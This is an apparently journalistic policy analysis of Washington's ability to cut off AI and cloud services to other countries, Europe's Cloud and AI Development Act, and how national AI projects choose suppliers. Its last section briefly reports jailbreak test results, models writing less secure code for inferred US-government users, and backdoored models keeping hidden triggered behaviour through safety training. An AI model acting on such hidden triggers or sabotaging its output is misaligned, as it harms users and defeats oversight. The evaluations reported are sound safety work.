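Rubio told American diplomats in July 2026 to deny that the government has a "magic button", according to The Straits Times' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech*. The cable argued that pausing narrow uses of a new technology, or testing it for 30 days, is not a kill switch. No single switch would turn off a country's services, but the ICC and Autistici cases show that Washington can seriously damage a named organisation just by adding it to a list.

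Cutting off a whole allied country would be far more expensive. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70% of the European cloud market, so their losses would be very large, and they would be unlikely to win all those customers back. Rudolph also points to the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that lets the EU retaliate by restricting services, investment or access to public contracts. Using it requires the approval of 55% of member states rather than unanimity, but the EU has never done so. Milward told the British MPs there was very little argument for cutting off an ally that buys so much American technology. The committee's chair replied that the United States had been threatening to invade Greenland.

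Threatening a cutoff has fewer drawbacks for Washington than imposing one, and is sometimes enough. In February 2026 the Treasury proposed barring the Swiss bank MBaer from the American financial system. The next day the bank dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation, and the Treasury never finalised the measure. MBaer was already in serious trouble, so the threat probably only hastened its end. The State Department is trying something similar with the International Criminal Court (ICC) by linking the length of its main wind-down licence to "meaningful progress" by member states on American complaints. The court paid salaries months in advance when it first feared sanctions, but in October it vowed to continue its work, and eight American allies, including Japan and the UK, promised to support it.

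Threats to cut off services also encourage customers to replace them. Suppose losing its cloud would cost a hospital group €100 million, and its managers put the chance of that at 1% a year. They should be willing to pay up to about €1 million a year for protection. If a well-publicized cutoff elsewhere raises their estimate to 5%, that sum rises to €5 million, and a European alternative that seemed too expensive may become worth buying. This can happen even if the US government never targets the hospitals. Foreign users of Anthropic's models had done nothing to provoke the June order.

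The threat is also a weak way to exclude Chinese AI. If Washington told Indonesia to ban Alibaba's Qwen models or lose its American cloud services, and Indonesia refused, carrying out the threat would remove Alibaba's main competitors from the country. Indonesians could still run Qwen on local machines. The threat is more believable against a company that needs dollars and American software than against a government that can turn to China.

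### Rules that would bind Washington

Chavez, who has held senior policy positions at Google and Microsoft, argues that providers cannot solve the problem because the powers belong to the government. Chavez proposes that Washington limit its use of those powers toward allies and trusted partners that keep their security commitments. The limits would cover systems whose failure would harm the public, such as those used in health care and critical infrastructure.

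The government could cut off such a partner only for listed reasons, including sanctions evasion, diversion of technology, a serious security breach or theft of model weights. It would normally give notice, cite its legal authority and allow time to fix the problem. Slower service or a supervised handover would come before a full cutoff, and essential public services would keep running throughout. If officials were worried about a model's abilities, they would have to choose the narrowest restriction that addressed the concern. That rule is aimed at orders like the one in June, after which G7 leaders reportedly discussed a special channel to restore access for trusted partners.

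Under Chavez's proposal, American criminal investigators would ask a foreign government body or infrastructure operator for its data directly, or go through its government, before turning to the cloud provider. Justice Department guidance from 2017 already favours asking the customer first. Asking first would expose secret intelligence work, so for that Chavez would write into law the limits and the review court that a 2022 presidential order created for surveillance of foreigners.

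Washington could test these rules in deals under its AI exports programme, where providers would also have to offer customer-held keys, access logs and a way to leave. There are precedents for a similar trade. After newspapers revealed in 2006 that the Treasury was searching SWIFT's banking records, allied governments won European oversight of the Treasury's requests. The US has also assured the UAE of chip supplies, although this protects only one favoured buyer.

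A president can revoke an executive promise. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's main order on AI on his first day back in office. Chavez concedes this, calling the present arrangement "permanent power, temporary restraint", but argues that breaking a public commitment has diplomatic consequences and that Congress should eventually make the rules law. A statute would be harder to revoke, but the emergency exception could still be abused, because in a dispute like the one over Fable 5 the government would presumably still be the first to judge how urgent the danger was.

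The GPS satellite navigation system offers a firmer model of commitment. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building new satellites without the ability to do so. Removing a capability is more convincing than promising not to use it, but an American provider can't give up the ability to cut off a cloud service, because the service needs the provider's constant work. Even the GPS commitment came too late to keep Europe from building its own system, Galileo, which was already under way.

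## The choices open to third countries

Europe built its own alternative to GPS, but almost no country could afford to build the whole AI stack. Governments outside the United States and China therefore have to decide which layers to get from foreign suppliers, and from whom. They can rely on American systems and negotiate the terms, build capacity at home, run Chinese open-weight models, or mix suppliers.

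### Four strategies

Abu Dhabi relies on American systems. Its government has budgeted $3.54 billion for a sovereign AI cloud that Oracle runs on more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects. The cloud keeps government data inside the emirate, but Oracle would have to obey an American order to stop the service. Abu Dhabi's main protection is the UAE's wider bargain with Washington over chips, investment and security, which gives American officials reasons not to issue such an order.

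Most governments have less to bargain with. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2026) describes the American offer as control over deployment. The partner decides how to configure an AI system and what rules govern its use, while the chips, the best models and the cloud services stay American. As of February 2026, the administration had not promised uninterrupted access or a right to move the work elsewhere if American policy changed, nor had it said whether a partner could add Chinese models.

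South Korea is building its own models. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1 from scratch with government support and published the weights for anyone to use. The model has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active at a time. Pretraining took about 73 days on at most 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, while OpenAI was using over 1,100 times as much compute at the end of 2025. According to The National Law Review, the government dropped the internet company Naver from its model programme for using pre-trained components that were not independent. The government did accept the use of American chips.

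A modest home-grown model can still be the best choice for a narrow job. Switzerland's Apertus, also trained from scratch, is well behind the leading models. But the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and the fine-tuned version translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

Singapore took the cheaper route of adapting a Chinese open-weight model, moving its flagship national model, SEA-LION, to a base from Alibaba's Qwen family. Egypt, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE also have national projects built on Qwen. Kazakhstan depends more heavily on China because the Chinese company 01.AI gave direct technical support for its AlemLLM model, which reportedly uses a proprietary base. A government that holds Qwen's weights can keep adapting them without Alibaba, but Kazakhstan may need 01.AI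 again for the next version of AlemLLM.

India uses a mix of suppliers. Its government allocates subsidised compute from several providers, pays for Indian-language models such as BharatGen and Sarvam, and runs AIKosha, a platform for Indian data. The country still relies heavily on American chips, and American cloud companies are expanding there, but Indian officials decide who gets the subsidised compute and on what terms.

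Having two suppliers helps only if the same event cannot stop both. If each had a 2% chance of failing in a given year and the risks were independent, the chance of both failing that year would be 0.04%. Using two American cloud companies does not give a country this protection against a US government order, because one order could stop both.

### Choosing AI for a health service

Suppose a middle-income country of 20 million people has 40 million medical consultations a year. Its health ministry wants AI to summarise each patient's record and draft a letter, which takes about 4,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.6 Sol, this would cost 5 cents per consultation, or $2 million a year.

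| Option | Who could switch it off | Who could read the records | Cost | Capability | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American closed model | The developer, or Washington through it | The provider, and US authorities through it | About $2 million a year for the model | The best available | High to the US |
| Model trained at home, on the ministry's servers | Nobody abroad | The country's own authorities | Training, servers and engineers | Well behind, though adapted to local needs | The US could refuse new chips |
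| Chinese open-weight model on the ministry's servers | Nobody abroad | The country's own authorities | Servers and engineers; the weights are free | Months behind the best | The US could refuse new chips; China could hold back new versions |
| Chinese open-weight model on a rented American cloud | The cloud company, or Washington through it | The cloud company, and US authorities through it | Rent and engineers | Months behind the best | High to the US, though the ministry could move its copy |
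| American model, with a local open-weight model as backup | Washington could stop only the American part | US authorities, for records sent to the American model | Both bills | The best available until a cutoff | Some to the US, and to China if the backup is Chinese |

Cost matters less here than people might expect, because two million dollars is a small sum for a national health service. The University of Cape Town received a grant of about $4.2 million for shared AI servers meant to serve roughly 100 researchers in the first year. Those servers have a different purpose, but the grant suggests that even a modest cluster could cost as much as two years' use of a leading American model at this volume.

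The comparison changes if use grows. AI agents that reread a whole record at every step might need 50 times as many tokens, which would raise the bill to $100 million. In July, DeepSeek charged less than a thirtieth of GPT-5.6 Sol's price per output token. At that level of use, a cheap model would be attractive for most of the work, whether it was Chinese or an American one such as GPT-5.4 mini.

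Financing and reliability may matter more than price or capability. Muhaj and Kennedy (2026) argue in *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* that capital is often the main constraint in emerging markets, so a supplier that brings a loan and engineers has an advantage over one with a better model. Models there also have to work in local languages and on limited infrastructure. They add that governments plan AI systems over several years and avoid suppliers whose access rules keep changing.

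A model several months behind the best is probably good enough for drafting letters. A ministry could run one locally and use an American model for difficult cases after removing names and other identifying details. It would need engineers to keep the servers running and would have to use its backup regularly to be sure it works. A ministry without those engineers might do better with an American cloud and a plan for leaving it.

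The right choice also depends on how bad a cutoff would be. Doctors can go back to writing their own letters for a few weeks. If AI were sorting emergency calls, the ministry would need a local system that could take over within minutes, even if it cost much more.

DeepSeek's own online service would be the worst choice for patient records, because the ministry would hold no copy of the model and China's National Intelligence Law could reach the company.

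### Europe's reaction to the June order

Three days after the June order, the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) wealthy democracies met at Evian in France. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports President Emmanuel Macron's warning that if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight, American AI companies would suffer along with the economies that depended on them, and that nobody would buy American AI under those conditions. He welcomed American recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026).

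German Chancellor Friedrich Merz made a milder appeal. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) quotes him as hoping for close coordination with Washington while admitting that Europe had to catch up. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi shared Macron's concern, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*.

Several delegations raised the idea of a "trusted partner" status with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Approved countries or companies would regain access to the restricted models, mainly to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. Anthropic had previously given access to Mythos 5 to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of energy, water and health care. The summit ended without an agreement, and Europeans regained access to Fable 5 only when Lutnick withdrew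 the order for everyone.

A trusted-partner channel would have restored access sooner, but Washington would still have chosen the partners and could have dropped them. It could also have asked partners to keep Chinese AI away from the models, as it did with chips in the Gulf, although the reports from Evian do not mention such a condition.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission published its technological sovereignty package on June 3, nine days before the order. The package included a revised Chips Act, an open-source strategy and a plan for using AI in energy, according to Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*. Its centrepiece was the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reports that EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in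 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

The Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It would also make public bodies assess the risk in each use of cloud services and choose a provider that meets one of four assurance levels. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) sets out the criteria.

| Level | Main requirements | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
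|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider is established in the EU and keeps its equipment and customers' data there | Yes |
| 2 | Staff and technical support are in the EU too; a foreign owner cannot read data, disrupt the service or make it apply foreign sanctions | Only if it can demonstrate this |
| 3 | Staff are EU citizens; no foreign country or company controls the provider | Only if the Commission recognises its home country and it meets extra safeguards |
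| 4 | No foreign control of the provider or of the software it uses | No |

According to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans*, the Commission expects about 70% of existing public-sector work to need only level 1 and only about 1% of public services to need level 4. Most of the disruption for American companies would therefore come at levels 2 and 3. At level 2, a European subsidiary of Microsoft would have to show that Washington could not make it drop a sanctioned customer, such as a judge at the International Criminal Court. That seems hard to show while the parent company controls its software. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the US CLOUD Act made the stricter requirements "difficult to reach".

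Chinese cloud companies might not reach even level 1. To reach it, a foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country does not require companies to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has required such reporting since 2021. American companies could therefore keep most European public contracts that Chinese companies could not win. But the Act does not stop a European cloud from running a Chinese open-weight model.

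Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents member governments, has settled its position on the Cloud and AI Development Act. Parliament's two lead negotiators, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report on November 11, 2026, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Van Lanschot warned that Europe's critical systems depend on foreign technology and that "someone else can switch it off".

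The rapporteurs' draft would extend the higher levels to critical activities of private companies in sectors such as health and energy. It would also replace national decisions about which uses need which level with a common EU list, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. On December 1 ministers took note of a progress report on the Act, TASR's *Ministerstvo* reports. At the same meeting they agreed a common position on a separate satellite law. Virkkunen said ministers broadly agreed on reducing Europe's dependence, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026). The EU aims to adopt the Act in late 2027.

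Some non-EU companies and groups consider the proposal discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). By contrast, the European think tank Open Future argues in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the Act is more "likely to preserve the status quo" than to build up European suppliers. If 70% of public work stays at level 1, Open Future is probably right about most of the market. The Act could still protect the systems whose loss would do the most harm.

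### European clouds on American chips

The four levels cover software but explicitly exclude hardware. A French-owned cloud company could therefore reach level 4 while running all its AI on Nvidia chips. If the levels included hardware, almost no provider could qualify, because Europe has no comparable AI chips of its own.

European ownership still limits what Washington can do. If the American government turned against a customer of that French company, it could not order the company to hand over data or close the account as directly as it could order Microsoft to. It could refuse the next shipment of chips, and the service would then fall behind over several years. CNAS describes national data centres as shifting dependence from one layer of American technology to another, but the customer could prepare for a gradual decline much more easily than for a sudden cutoff.

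The models may be American as well, whether open-weight ones such as Meta's Llama or closed ones that the cloud provider offers by agreement with the developer. France's Mistral is the main European alternative. The National Law Review describes Mistral's current flagship as a strong open-weight model but not a frontier one. The Act's criteria for levels 2 and 3 allow foreign software if the provider blocks remote features that could disrupt the service and plans how it would switch away from the software. At level 4, a foreign company may not control the software's development, and it is unclear from the criteria whether a downloaded copy of Llama would meet this requirement.

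Europe is also unlikely to gain a much larger share of the world's compute. Europe 2031 puts its current share at about 5% and projects slightly more than 5% in 2031, after a brief rise to 8% in 2028. The forecast counts known and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. It projects that European capacity will grow tenfold, from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, with 37% of it in France. Europe's share barely changes because the world total is projected to reach about 370 gigawatts.

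Some announced sites may never open, and the forecasters may have missed others. Their figures also include American-owned sites in Europe. In a more ambitious scenario, Europe reaches 15%, with most of the gain coming from the American share. That would take about 56 gigawatts, 35 more than the forecasters expect. Europe would still buy most of its chips from American companies.

### National projects in other regions

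CNAS counted 184 sovereign AI projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one in January 2023. These are projects that a government backs with substantial public money and links to national interests. Most are small, and 40% of the countries have only one. The ten largest spenders account for about 90% of disclosed investment, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. These investment totals mix announced plans with money already spent.

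More than three-fifths of these projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those include an American company, so American companies are involved in about half of all projects. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects.

India has 11 projects, more than any other country. It added four infrastructure programmes in the first half of 2026, including one of its largest compute clusters. In the Gulf, the UAE uses both American-run data centres and Qwen. In Southeast Asia, the Malaysian state of Sarawak has its own project, and Cambodia and the Philippines started their first ones in 2026.

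Ghana and South Africa launched the first compute projects that CNAS has recorded in sub-Saharan Africa. Ghana is one of eight countries, mostly in Africa and South Asia, where Richardson and colleagues found Chinese data-centre operators but no American ones as of 2024. In such a country, the US government has no American operator to give orders to, and the Chinese government may have authority over the company that runs the largest sites. In the five countries with both American and Chinese operators, American companies had the larger share of investment in all but Namibia, where the shares were equal.

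In Latin America, Chile is developing a regional model called Latam-GPT, and the Dominican Republic, Paraguay and Uruguay started their first projects in 2026. Brazil has announced two data centres with a combined capacity of 2.5 gigawatts, more than Europe 2031 forecasts for all of Europe's AI sites at the end of 2026. Both Brazilian data centres may need American licences for their chips.

### Whether American pressure drives countries towards China

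The geopolitical strategist Jake Sotiriadis argues in the Washington Examiner article *America’s AI edge is trust. China is betting we’ll squander it* (2026) that Washington's unpredictability helps China sell its models as a way to escape American control. Days after the June order, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, and the company's shares rose by as much as 48%. Chinese state media contrasted the model's openness with the American restrictions. The rise in the share price shows that investors expected more demand, but it doesn't show that any government had switched to Chinese models.

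The reported contract changes favoured European companies. *Trump's AI kill switch rankles G7 summit* reports that Germany's domestic intelligence agency was adopting software from the French company ChapsVision and that the German military would stop using AI tools from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Britain was reviewing Palantir's contract with its National Health Service. The report appeared within days of the order, so officials had probably been considering these changes before the order was issued. The changes also concern data-analysis software, and buyers may have different alternatives for that than for a leading AI model.

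Usage data suggest a shift towards Chinese models, but the cause is harder to establish. Use of Chinese models on the OpenRouter marketplace tripled in June, and they were still leading in November, long after Fable 5 had returned. If buyers had reacted only to the order, some of that growth should have disappeared. Chinese models were also cheap and improving, and many OpenRouter customers are American companies. To isolate the effect of the order, researchers would need to follow the same foreign buyers before and after June 12 and compare those who lost a model with those who had never used it.

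CNAS's figures on national models end in June, so they mostly reflect decisions made before the order. Chinese models were largely absent from these projects before 2025, but by mid-2026 they were part of projects in six countries. Earlier American restrictions, including the chip caps of January 2025, may have contributed, and so may improvements in Qwen. American models still account for three-fifths of the foreign bases, and 14 of the 25 projects that disclose a foreign base use Llama. In an earlier edition of the index, 23 of 50 model projects built on existing weights, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*.

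There is better evidence that governments are trying to depend less on any foreign supplier. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and the August update, though some may have partners they haven't named. About 40% of national model projects now train from scratch, and CNAS attributes the growth partly to fear of losing access to foreign providers. Chatham House similarly finds that mistrust of American law is pushing middle powers towards sovereign clouds, domestic compute and open-source models. Some of those open models are Chinese, so a government can end up using Chinese AI without choosing China as a partner.

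American pressure has also pushed buyers away from Chinese suppliers, as when G42 promised to drop Chinese hardware. It seems to work best on hardware, where Chinese companies have little to sell, and worst on models that anyone can download. Five months is too short to judge decisions about national infrastructure, which take years.

### What dependence on Chinese suppliers costs

A country that replaces American AI with Chinese AI takes on different risks. Sotiriadis cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The DeepSeek model also repeated four times as many misleading claims that matched the Chinese government's positions as the American models did. CAISI ran those tests in 2025, before DeepSeek V4 was released, so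 newer models may behave differently.

These flaws matter more in some uses than in others. A doctor drafting a letter has no reason to attack the model, and hospital letters rarely involve politically sensitive subjects such as Taiwan. A public chatbot would face people who try to misuse it, and a school that used the model to teach history could pass on Beijing's account of events. The ministry could add filters or retrain a model it runs itself, but it would first need people who could find the problems.

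Hidden behaviour is harder to guard against. Sotiriadis also cites a study by the consultancy Booz Allen, in which Chinese models wrote less secure code when they inferred that the user worked for the American government. The study does not prove that anyone intended this, and a foreign health service would not necessarily trigger it. Research led by Anthropic found that models trained to hide harmful behaviour until a trigger appears can keep that behaviour through later safety training. This finding applies to models from any country, so a government that distrusts both Washington and Beijing has reason to test American models too.

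Buying a complete Chinese system creates more dependence than downloading a Chinese model. A ministry that runs Qwen on its own Nvidia servers can replace it with Llama or Mistral if it has kept its data and tests in a form that works with any model. If a Chinese company also supplies the servers, the cloud service and the engineers, the ministry has to replace all of them at once to switch. It would have to do so while Huawei's chips are scarce and American rules might discourage other suppliers from working on the same equipment.
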